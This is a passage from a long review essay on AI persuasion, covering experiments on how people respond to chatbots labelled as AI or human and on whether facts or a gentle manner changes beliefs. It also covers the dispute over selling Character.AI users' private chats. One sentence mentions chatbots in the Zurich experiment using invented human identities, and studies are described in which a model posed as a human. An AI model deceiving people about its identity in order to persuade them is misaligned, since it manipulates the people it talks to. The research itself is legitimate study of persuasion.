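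On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms of a proposed sale of Character.AI users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their objections. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. People had talked about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes with characters posing as therapists or physicians. Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address. The company's privacy policy had said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the buyer would not have to follow that policy or delete anyone's data on request.

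The company answered some of these objections on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which named the same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the winner with an offer of over $32 million. The company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said the new owner would run the platform and needed the chats so that users could keep their accounts and histories. It also said it would not transfer accounts belonging to under-18s. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

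The company has a point, since many users would be upset to lose months of conversation, and a buyer cannot run the service for them without the records. But an adult who confided in a character in 2024 chose to trust one company, and a different one may soon hold what they wrote. This matters even if nobody at either company thinks less of them, because a leak or resale could later expose the chats to someone who would.

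The man would face the same risk if he told a chatbot about the vaccine and his cousin's missed appointment. He would avoid an awkward conversation with his sister but create a written confession that he doesn't control. A company that relies on people feeling safe enough to reconsider their beliefs should tell them before they start what records it keeps, who can read them, and what happens to them if the company is sold.

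Such a warning might make people more guarded and more inclined to stick to what they have typed, as Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck to answers they couldn't erase. A chat that really disappears would avoid that problem, and the company could truthfully tell the man that nobody will read what he types.

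## Whether people revise more when they think the speaker is an AI

If people feel less judged by a machine, they may also be readier to change their minds when talking to one. To test this, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only who people think is speaking. If they just compared a chatbot with a nurse, the chatbot might change more minds because it knew more or wrote better.

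### What a source label isolates

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes three ways to compare AI with human persuaders. Some researchers show people messages from both without saying who wrote them, which compares the writing. Others say truthfully who wrote each message, which mixes the effect of the writing with the effect of knowing its source. In a source-label experiment, researchers tell some people that an AI wrote the messages and tell others that a human wrote the same messages, so only the stated source differs.

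People can judge a message quite differently depending on who they think wrote it. Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated AI-written vaccine messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency, when they didn't know who had written them, but preferred the CDC's when they knew.

Suppose researchers show the same reply about a vaccine's side effects to hundreds of people who have called the vaccine dangerous for years. They tell some of them, chosen at random, that an AI wrote the reply, and tell the rest that a student wrote it. Any reliable difference between the two groups then comes from the label.

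In a live conversation, researchers can keep only the model and its instructions the same. If people argue more with a model labeled as a student, it has more objections to answer, so its replies differ between the two sets of conversations. The label still causes any difference in the results, but part of its effect comes through what the model says.

Labeling the speaker as an AI or a human also changes several impressions at once. Suppose people find it less embarrassing to back down in front of an AI, which lowers their confidence in a false belief by an extra 4 points, but they also trust the AI less, which cancels that extra drop. The experiment would find no difference between the labels even though embarrassment mattered. To detect the effect of embarrassment, researchers therefore also need to measure how embarrassed people felt, or vary it directly.

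### More openness to an AI's opposing view

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, found that messages labeled as coming from an AI had an advantage. In four experiments, about 2,100 people in total read a message arguing against their own view. Two of the experiments concerned universal healthcare. Participants rated how biased and how informative the source was, and how much it wanted to persuade them.

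| Supposed source of the message | Bias | Informativeness | Intent to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: ChatGPT | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| First experiment: another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| Second experiment: ChatGPT | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Second experiment: an expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

Participants thought ChatGPT was fairer and better informed than even the expert. This fits the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are neutral and accurate. Tormala said in an interview for *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) that people assume someone on the other side is uninformed, biased and trying to win, so they tend to dismiss what that person says. Ballot and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they thought an AI had produced them.

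In the third experiment, on vaccination, people were more receptive to a message from Google's chatbot Bard than to the same message from a social media influencer. They were also more willing to share it and to look for more information. The fourth experiment, on gun control, compared Google's PaLM 2 model with an advocacy group. People were again more receptive to the AI, and those assigned to it felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side.

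An AI can easily seem more neutral than an influencer or an advocacy group, since an advocacy group exists to persuade. The experiments mostly measured openness, meaning willingness to hear the other side out, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence of attitude change preliminary. Participants only read a message, so they didn't have to back down in front of its sender. They may have been more open because the AI seemed fair, rather than because it spared them embarrassment.

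The advantage also appeared when people who supported vaccines read the case against them, so it did not depend on the message being right. Tormala warned that the same openness could help misinformation spread. An AI label that made the man more willing to reconsider could also make his sister more open to the claim that the vaccine is dangerous.

### No difference in conversations about conspiracy theories

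Boissin and colleagues asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that experts reject, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which the researchers introduced to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Average confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

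A result like this can mean that an experiment was too small, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured the model without label or style by about 518,000 to 1. The other model contained six extra terms (the label, the style and four interactions involving them), so the figure is evidence against including all six together. It doesn't show how large an effect the label alone might still have.

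*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* gives a clearer limit on how much more readily people yield to an AI. AI-written political messages shifted participants' views of various policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label was 1.0 point less effective than the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less effective to 0.8 points more. Any advantage for the AI label in this setting is therefore probably less than one point. Most participants believed the label they saw (95% for the AI and 89% for the human). But they also had nobody to reply to, and may have had no public position on the policies to abandon.

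Participants in Boissin and colleagues' experiment had a conversation, but the human label was weaker because an "expert" is only implicitly human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group wrote as if they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

People in the expert group were also more likely to quit before the end (47.5% against 42.7%). If those who disliked being corrected by an expert were the ones who left, the results would overstate how persuasive the expert was and could hide an advantage for the AI. When the researchers assumed that nobody who quit had changed their mind, they still found no difference.

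In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers who ran a separate study likewise report little evidence that ChatGPT persuaded people because it was an AI. They add that if ChatGPT's influence did depend on seeming objective, it might not last if public attitudes changed.

### The human label worked better

Ballot and colleagues thought the topic might explain Boissin's result. Health is a sensitive subject, so they expected people to worry more about losing face and the AI label to help more. They recruited American and British adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. The participants were therefore much like the man before he began to have doubts.

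Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory over three rounds. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the claim of a human speaker believable, they delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. A control group talked to the AI about their experiences with the fire department.

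| What the researchers told participants | Average change in confidence (0–100) | Share whose confidence fell below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| They were discussing the theory with a human | −12.9 | 18% |
| They were discussing the theory with an AI | −7.1 | 12% |
| They were discussing the fire department with an AI | +0.8 | under 1% |

The human label was nearly twice as effective as the AI label. It made no difference which of the three humans people thought they were talking to. The 5.9-point gap in average confidence was statistically significant, but the gap between 18% and 12% was not.

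The ratings also went against the prediction. People in the AI group felt a slightly greater threat to their face (d = 0.24) and to their freedom to decide (d = 0.26), and they rated their partner as clearly less neutral (d = 0.52). They did not argue back significantly less and, if anything, tended to argue back more.

The researchers then estimated that the impression of neutrality could account for 3.9 points of the 5.9-point gap. Face threat accounted for almost none, because people who felt more threatened changed their minds about as much as those who felt less threatened. In this experiment, the AI did not spare people's face, and there was no sign that doing so would have made them revise their beliefs more.

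The experiment is still a weak test of the face-saving effect, mainly because its measure of face captures whether the replies hurt rather than how embarrassing it is to back down. The researchers adapted a scale for threats to a person's identity, with items such as "The responses I received undermined my sense of self-worth". Someone could disagree with that statement and still hate admitting he was wrong.

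People also gave these ratings after the conversation, so the ratings may partly reflect how it went. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which people whom an AI persuaded came to like AI more, while those who resisted came to like it less. Someone who has just spent three rounds defending his theory against a chatbot may call it biased because he is annoyed.

The researchers also excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, who doubted that they were talking to a human. The people who remained may have been more trusting and easier to persuade. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, the human label would still have led by about 4 points. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, the lead would have been under 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The excluded people did not differ noticeably in age, education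 or initial belief, but the researchers didn't measure how trusting they were.

The chatbot's manner may also have mattered. To make it believable that the speaker was human while keeping the messages comparable, a second copy of the model rewrote every reply in a human-like tone, which made the replies less polite and more likely to disagree. People who expect a chatbot to be courteous may have found this one rude. Ballot and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, since the human-like style made no difference under either label in Boissin's experiment. But their own result applies to a fairly blunt AI, and a politer one might have threatened people's face less.

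### Arguing less with an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model always argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to another participant. Again, those who knew they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also argued back less, disagreeing openly less often, using fewer words such as "but" and "however", and giving fewer reasons for their own position.

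A defender of the face-saving effect would expect this, since people who don't feel judged have less to defend. Tomaino's explanation is instead that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they argue when they think they might succeed. In pilot studies, participants rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its programming. They saw little point in arguing with it, so they spent less time thinking of reasons for what they already believed.

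Other researchers have found the same belief among consumers. In experiments reported in *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (2025), customers who received a bad decision from an AI were more likely to turn to a human to get it changed, because they thought a human would be easier to persuade.

Tomaino and Jung tested their explanation in three ways:

- They told participants that the AI could be persuaded. People argued with it more, and its advantage shrank.
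- They gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. This had the same effect.
- They replaced the conversation with a single message that participants could not answer. The AI lost its advantage.

Telling people that an AI can be persuaded may also make it seem more like a person, and so more capable of judging them. Giving people the goal of persuading is a better test because it adds no information about the AI, and it still made them argue more. Together, these results make a lack of incentive to argue a better explanation than a lack of embarrassment. The topic also supports this explanation, since few people would be embarrassed to come around to evening exercise.

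Tomaino's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they are hard to compare with the 5.9 points in the COVID-19 experiment. It is also unclear whether people hold back in the same way when a belief matters to them. The man has argued about the vaccine at birthdays and may argue about it with an AI too. If people do argue less with an AI, critics who worry about people lowering their guard have some support, even if embarrassment isn't the reason. But arguing less could be good or bad for a person's judgment.

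### Warning people that the AI is biased

The experiments so far varied whether people thought a human or a machine was speaking, which also varied everything they associate with each. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) varied only how neutral an AI seemed. All 2,144 American participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT. Each held a belief about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and ChatGPT argued against it over three rounds.

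Before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed each participant a blank screen or one of three warnings. The general warning was that AI systems can be biased. The light partisan warning was that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party the participant opposed. The heavy partisan warning added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi).

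Participants who saw the blank screen moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the light warning moved 0.93 points, and those who saw the heavy warning moved 0.86, which is 28% less than with the blank screen (95% interval 16–40%). Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion more than the general one did. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34% reversed it completely with the blank screen, compared with 22% with the heavy warning.

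People who saw the heavy warning also wrote more and argued more. In the COVID-19 experiment, people rated the chatbot's neutrality only after talking to it, which made cause and effect harder to separate. Here the warning came first, so it must have caused the drop in persuasion. Perceived neutrality therefore helps an AI persuade people, though most of the effect remained without it.

The warning may also have made it more embarrassing to concede. A Democrat who concedes a point to a chatbot that seems to side with Trump may feel that she is conceding to him. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't measure this, so some of the 28% could be due to embarrassment. The man could be in a similar position if people on his parents' forum have told him that chatbots say what drug companies want.

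### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Subject | Who the human was supposed to be | What people did | Which label did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | healthcare, vaccination, gun control | a participant, an expert, an influencer or an advocacy group | read a message | AI (mostly openness) |
| Boissin and colleagues | conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | an "expert" | had a conversation | neither |
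| *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* | public policies | a human author | read a message | neither |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker | had a conversation | human |
| Tomaino and Jung | everyday opinions | another participant | had a conversation | AI |

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their own health is at stake. Ji and Zhang's studies, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, support this. An "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. But the health topic can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues found that AI had an advantage on vaccination too.

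The choice of human speaker probably matters more. An influencer may seem to be selling something, while a trainee social worker has no obvious reason to mislead anyone about COVID-19. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that their human characters may have seemed unusually neutral, rather than the AI unusually biased. The man would probably find a chatbot more neutral than his sister, who has argued with him for years, but less neutral than a polite student he had never met. Findings on experts are also mixed. Lu's participants thought ChatGPT was better informed than an expert. But in a study by Teigen and colleagues, cited in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people found an argument less persuasive when it came from an "AI expert" than from a human one.

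Opinions of AI may also have changed between the studies. Lu and colleagues used the name Bard, which Google dropped in February 2024, while Ballot and colleagues used a model released in 2025. By then, people had been disappointed by chatbots more often and had read more bad news about them. The partisan warnings show that an AI can become less persuasive when people stop seeing it as neutral. But Tomaino and Jung found an advantage for AI in experiments published in 2026, so unless they collected their data much earlier, a general loss of trust is not the full explanation.

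Some of the disagreement is harder to explain. Tomaino and Jung found no advantage for AI when people could not reply, but Lu's participants favoured the AI even though they could not reply. Both results could be right if an AI label makes people more willing to listen to a message but not more likely to agree with it. Tomaino and Jung also found that people used fewer words such as "but" with an AI, whereas Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in the words people used to connect their arguments. People may argue for fun with another participant but not with an expert, so these results may again differ because the studies compared the AI with different kinds of human. To test these explanations, researchers would have to use the same procedure over the same period, with several topics and several kinds of human.

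### What the experiments say about face

None of these experiments shows that people revise their beliefs more because an AI spares them embarrassment. Where the AI label helped, the researchers had evidence for a different explanation, either that the AI seemed fairer and better informed or that people saw no point in arguing with it. Only Ballot and colleagues appear to have measured threat to face, and they found slightly more of it with the AI.

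The closest thing to positive evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in ten-minute debates against GPT-4 or a real person, then said which they thought they had faced. The odds of moving towards the opponent's view were 37% higher among people who thought they had debated an AI (95% interval 3–83%). Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to accept losing when their opponent isn't human.

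They also point out that the causation could be reversed, since people may have concluded that an AI wrote an argument because they found it well written. The researchers had also told participants which side to defend, and someone who gives up a position he was assigned ten minutes earlier has much less to be embarrassed about than the man does with the vaccine.

The supposed humans in these experiments were also strangers whom participants knew only through text and would never meet, so they had little power to embarrass anyone. If backing down in front of an unseen student causes almost no embarrassment, replacing the student with an AI can't reduce it much. The man's sister, by contrast, remembers the cousin's missed appointment and will be at the next birthday. He might find it far easier to back down in front of a chatbot than in front of her, and a comparison between an AI and an anonymous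 student would not detect that.

A better experiment would recruit people who have defended a belief in front of family or friends and have them discuss it with a chatbot they know to be an AI. The researchers would tell half of them beforehand that a friend or relative who has heard them defend the belief will read the conversation, and promise the other half that nobody they know will see it. The chatbot would seem equally knowledgeable and neutral to both groups. If the people promised privacy changed their minds more, and the difference lasted after the researchers had shown everyone's conversation to such a friend or relative, that would be good evidence for the face-saving effect.

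## Whether facts or a gentle manner does the work in AI dialogues

Researchers can also study the question by telling everyone truthfully that they are talking to an AI, then varying what it says and how it says it. A chatbot discussing a vaccine usually offers evidence and kindness together, so researchers can remove one at a time. If the chatbot changes just as many minds without the kindness, the kindness was not needed. A large drop after removing the evidence would mean that the evidence was responsible for most of the persuasion.

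A 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand prompted much of this research. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons, then had an AI argue against it. The conversations shifted these beliefs a lot (d = 0.79 and 1.15 in two experiments), and the change was still there two months later, although many psychologists had assumed that no short conversation could shift such beliefs. The AI was well informed, courteous and patient, and people talked to it in private, so any of these could have caused the change.

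### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Each participant explained the theory, and a language model summarised it in one sentence. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), usually talked with the AI for three rounds, and then rated the sentence again.

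| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: baseline | nothing | 10.9 |
| First experiment: Just-the-Facts | told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| First experiment: Concise | told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| First experiment: Overt | told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
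| First experiment: Adversarial | told participants that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| First experiment: No Facts | forbade the AI to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second experiment: baseline | nothing | 14.6 |
| Second experiment: Single Message | replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second experiment: Control | had the AI discuss an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

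Only the ban on facts clearly weakened the effect. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead. It asked one person, who thought the US government had orchestrated the September 11 attacks, to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, and that person's confidence stayed at 60. Another, who thought the government was hiding the truth about UFOs, read about childhood tales of hidden treasure, and their confidence dropped from 85 to 10. On average, confidence fell about a third as far as in the baseline version. Some of that fall may not have come from the AI's appeals, since people in the second experiment became slightly less confident after chatting about pets, firefighters or doctors.

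The researchers also had a model rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five categories. One category, rapport, covered validating the person, looking for common ground and attending to the feelings behind the belief. The AI that could not use facts built as much rapport as the baseline AI but lost most of its effect. The AI that merely informed people built far less rapport than the baseline (by 1.42 standard deviations) but offered about as much factual rebuttal, and the researchers detected no reduction in its effect.

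Suppose the man who has called a vaccine dangerous for years gets one of two replies. The first praises him for caring about his family and compares rumours to a children's whispering game. The second leaves out the pleasantries and gives the number of people the trials followed and the side effects doctors found. If his belief is like those in the experiment, the second reply would probably do more to change his mind.

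The researchers also estimated how each strategy was related to belief change, holding the others constant. Each extra standard deviation of factual rebuttal was associated with a further fall of 4.9 points, and each extra standard deviation of citing sources and experts with a fall of 3.2 points. The figure for rapport was close to zero (−0.1, 95% interval −2.2 to 1.9). These correlations could mislead if, for example, the AI tried harder to build rapport with people who seemed hostile. The comparison with the AI that merely informed people is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to it at random.

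Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference either. This partly answers critics who suspect that such influence works only while people are unaware of it. However, the researchers didn't disclose the purpose of the AI's pleasant manner, so a critic could still say that participants were unaware of that purpose.

Reading a single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation (95% interval 58–101%). Nobody listened patiently to these readers over several rounds, so patience can't explain most of the effect. But they also had nobody to back down to, which makes reading a message one of the least embarrassing ways to encounter a counterargument.

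After the first experiment, participants whose confidence had fallen explained what had persuaded them. Most cited facts, evidence and logic. Some mentioned that the AI was polite or patient. These answers fit the other results, but people may not notice that feeling unjudged helped them, or may not want to say so.

### Why embarrassment could still matter

*Just the Facts* is strong evidence that an AI can change beliefs without much warmth. It says less about embarrassment, for three reasons.

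The first experiment could reliably detect only large differences. It had an 80% chance of finding a gap of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect of 10.9 points. If feeling unjudged accounted for 3 of those 10.9 points, the researchers would probably have missed it.

Participants in every version also read the same reassurance that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental" and that their participation was confidential. Even the people who expected a debate read this. The AI they debated had the same instructions as the baseline AI and was not told to act like an opponent.

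Finally, no version made the AI contemptuous or let friends or relatives see a participant back down. The AI that only informed people was less friendly, but an encyclopaedia isn't friendly either, and few people feel judged by one. So even without the polite manner, people had little reason to fear being judged. To isolate how much the fear of embarrassment affects whether people change their minds, the researchers would have had to test a version that gave people reason to fear judgment.

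Some of their other results seem relevant to saving face but are hard to interpret. In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the most such support, the conversation still lowered confidence in the theory by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. People who had often heard counterarguments and discussed the belief with people who disagreed also changed about as much as others. These results could mean that having a position to defend makes no difference, or that a private conversation spares these people the embarrassment that normally holds them back. Only a comparison with a public conversation could tell the two explanations apart.

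The version without facts is also an imperfect test of kindness. The AI was not allowed to use reasoning or evidence, and it often changed the subject. When participants explained their reaction, 24% complained that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other versions. A skilled listener with no facts to offer might do better than an AI that keeps avoiding the question.

The man's subject is a further reason for caution. Average confidence fell by more than 20 points among people who thought the Moon landings were a hoax, but rose by 5.6 points among people who believed that COVID vaccines cause widespread harm. Only 14 people held the vaccine belief, and there was no comparison group, so the rise may mean nothing. Still, it would be rash to assume that facts work as well on a belief about vaccines as on one about the Moon.

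### More information than a person can type

If AI dialogues change beliefs mainly through information, an AI should have an advantage over people simply because it can supply so much of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against several groups of human persuaders in text conversations, mostly about British policy. The humans included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

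On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI still changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers did, and 8.2 more than ordinary members of the public did. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so the study didn't test whether people feel less judged by a machine. Some participants may have guessed which it was, since the AI wrote nearly 300 words in under a second while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

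The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. The coached debaters tied with the AI once the researchers slowed it to human speed and made it write messages of human length.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less (both nearly 12 points lower out of 100). They also felt less understood (6.8 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (6.4 points). The limit therefore mostly removed information, but it also made the AI a less appealing conversation partner, which could explain some of the lost persuasion.

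Other results support the view that information does the persuading. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, which raises the separate question of whether people can tell good arguments from bad. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to listening when the facts weren't working.

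Lin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in dialogues about the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *Just the Facts* reports that their AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they could no longer make factual claims. Information therefore matters beyond conspiracy theories, even in elections, which also involve loyalties and values.

Information may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. People who said they had learned more changed their attitudes more, but were no more likely to act. The man could accept that the vaccine is safe and still not ring the clinic.

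A different kind of fact may help with that. Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, which explained what a small donation achieves, raised about 15 pence more per person. Participants also found it more empathetic than the fundraisers, so the AI again combined facts with a pleasant manner.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So the man might need to go through the evidence more than once, or act on it while it is fresh.

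### Where a non-judgmental manner seemed to matter

The best-known evidence that a gentle manner matters comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers go door to door, ask voters about their experiences, listen without judging and tell stories of their own. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) tested this on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect, but those that also included the non-judgmental exchange of stories made voters less hostile for at least four months.

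This looks like the opposite of what happened with conspiracy theories, but exchanging stories gives people both a sympathetic listener and something new to think about. A voter who hears how an immigrant neighbour lives has learned something, even if nobody has cited a statistic.

In 2025, *Listen for a change*, by Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, tested whether listening makes persuasion more effective. The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) reports that 1,485 Americans had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with trained canvassers. The researchers separately varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether the canvasser listened well. Good listening increased trust and made people less defensive, but it did not make the conversation more persuasive. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds* suggests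 that what people hear, especially personal stories, may matter more.

This result is some evidence against the face-saving effect, because if defensiveness were the main thing keeping people from changing their minds, making them less defensive should have helped. But the canvassers were strangers, so participants may have had little face to lose in front of them either way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that listening alone doesn't persuade people than that embarrassment never stops them from changing their minds.

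A chatbot has no life story, which is why those in the Zurich experiment used invented identities, but it can adopt the style of a good listener. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel tested different chatbot styles in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Each participant discussed whichever of four issues they held the most extreme view on: gun regulation, energy, the federal budget or the war in Ukraine. They all knew they were talking to an AI. One version argued firmly and avoided any wording that might sound receptive. Another made its case while acknowledging the participant's points, hedging its claims and asking questions.

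The firm and listening versions both made people's positions less extreme than a chat about firefighters did, and by almost the same amount (d = 0.28 and 0.27, respectively). The two styles differed in their other effects.

| Measured right after the conversation | Advantage of the listening version over the firm one (d) |
|---|---|
| Less extreme position on the issue | close to 0 |
| Warmth towards people who disagree | 0.55 |
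| Better opinion of their character | 0.31 |
| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | 0.29 |
| Willingness to talk to the same AI again | 1.35 |

The listening version also made people more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge of the issue (d = 0.26). It left people feeling warmer towards their opponents than the firm version did, partly because the firm version made them feel colder. Compared with the chat about firefighters, the listening version raised warmth by only 0.23. An AI can therefore do some harm by being brusque as well as some good by being receptive.

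The experiments could have missed a small difference in how far the two styles moved people's positions. The firm version may also have been too mild to embarrass anyone, so we can't tell from these experiments what happens when people feel humiliated.

### What happens when the speaker is rude

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, came closer to testing contempt. They asked about 3,300 people in the US and UK for their position on a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument, which participants were to imagine coming from someone on social media. The researchers varied whether the counterargument was respectful or disrespectful, whether it used evidence or emotion, whether the writer seemed open to compromise, and which party the writer supported.

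A respectful tone made people more open to other views and raised the chance of a reasoned and civil reply by nine percentage points. People who got a disrespectful message thought its argument was weaker and its writer less well informed, whether or not it contained evidence. But tone had no detectable effect on people's positions or on how certain they were of them.

Evidence made no difference to participants' positions either, compared with an emotional argument, so this result can't show whether facts or tone matters more. It also doesn't establish that people change their minds despite contempt. The participants had chosen issues they cared about and read only one message, so there may have been little change for any feature of the message to affect.

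In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans either debate an issue with an AI or discuss it in a friendlier, collaborative way. Another 58 wrote essays without an AI. Some participants defended their own view, while others had to argue against it.

Among people defending their own view, debate and discussion narrowed the gap between how they felt about their own side and the other side about equally. The researchers had expected debate to backfire for this group, because it would make people fend off challenges and resent their opponent. Among people arguing against their own view, discussion narrowed the gap more than debate did (d = 0.26). The researchers had predicted this because they thought a cooperative conversation would feel safer.

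Manner mattered only to the people with less to defend, which is odd if a gentle manner works by saving face. One explanation is that arguing for the other side is hard, and people do it better with a helpful partner. Another is that the debates were not harsh enough to make anyone more stubborn. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which a chatbot with a combative style led people to strengthen their own counterarguments, while a persuasive style encouraged them to reflect. A structured debate may be closer to the persuasive style than to the combative one.

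### Changing beliefs and changing feelings

In these experiments, manner affected people's feelings about their opponents and their openness to other views more reliably than it affected their beliefs. The evidence doesn't prove that this pattern holds generally, because only the conspiracy experiments measured belief in a claim that evidence could settle, while most of the others measured opinions on policy. Feelings may also be easier than beliefs to change for a few minutes, and neither Hruschka and Appel nor Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues checked whether their effects lasted.

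There is good reason to expect this pattern, though. How politely someone discusses a vaccine is no evidence about whether it causes a certain side effect. But if someone who disagrees with you listens carefully and treats you with respect, that is some evidence that they, and perhaps others on their side, are less arrogant than you thought.

That reasoning is weaker when the courtesy comes from an AI. Participants who talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer towards human opponents, although a chatbot's patience is very weak evidence of how patient those opponents are. If the man comes away from a chatbot thinking better of doctors, he may be right about them, but he has based that view on how a company instructed its model. So an AI that makes people feel warmer towards the other side is not always appealing to their reason, even when most people would welcome the result.

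Manner may also affect belief in a way these experiments could not measure. The researchers paid their participants, which gave them a reason to finish a conversation they disliked. The man has no such reason, and if a chatbot begins by treating him as a fool, he can close the window before it gets to the evidence. The largest difference Hruschka and Appel found was in whether people would talk to the same AI again, and people who come back will hear more facts. A gentle manner could therefore change beliefs outside the laboratory by keeping people in the conversation, even if it adds little to the force of each argument.

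It could also help the man talk to his sister, because people who had talked to the listening version were somewhat more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them.

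## Whether lower resistance helps people tell good arguments from bad

A gentle manner may keep someone talking to a chatbot, but that helps them only if they have the discernment to accept its sound arguments and reject its unsound ones. Most experiments on AI dialogues measured how far people moved, often towards a view that the researchers had good reason to think true, so someone who believed everything a polite chatbot said would have scored very well.

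### An invented example

Suppose the man hears 200 arguments about vaccines over the years, some for and some against, and 100 of them are sound. These figures are invented to illustrate how many he might accept.

| How he feels while listening | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Sound share of what he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 67% |
| Comfortable, and a better judge of arguments | 50 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 81% |
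| Comfortable, and less critical | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 56% |

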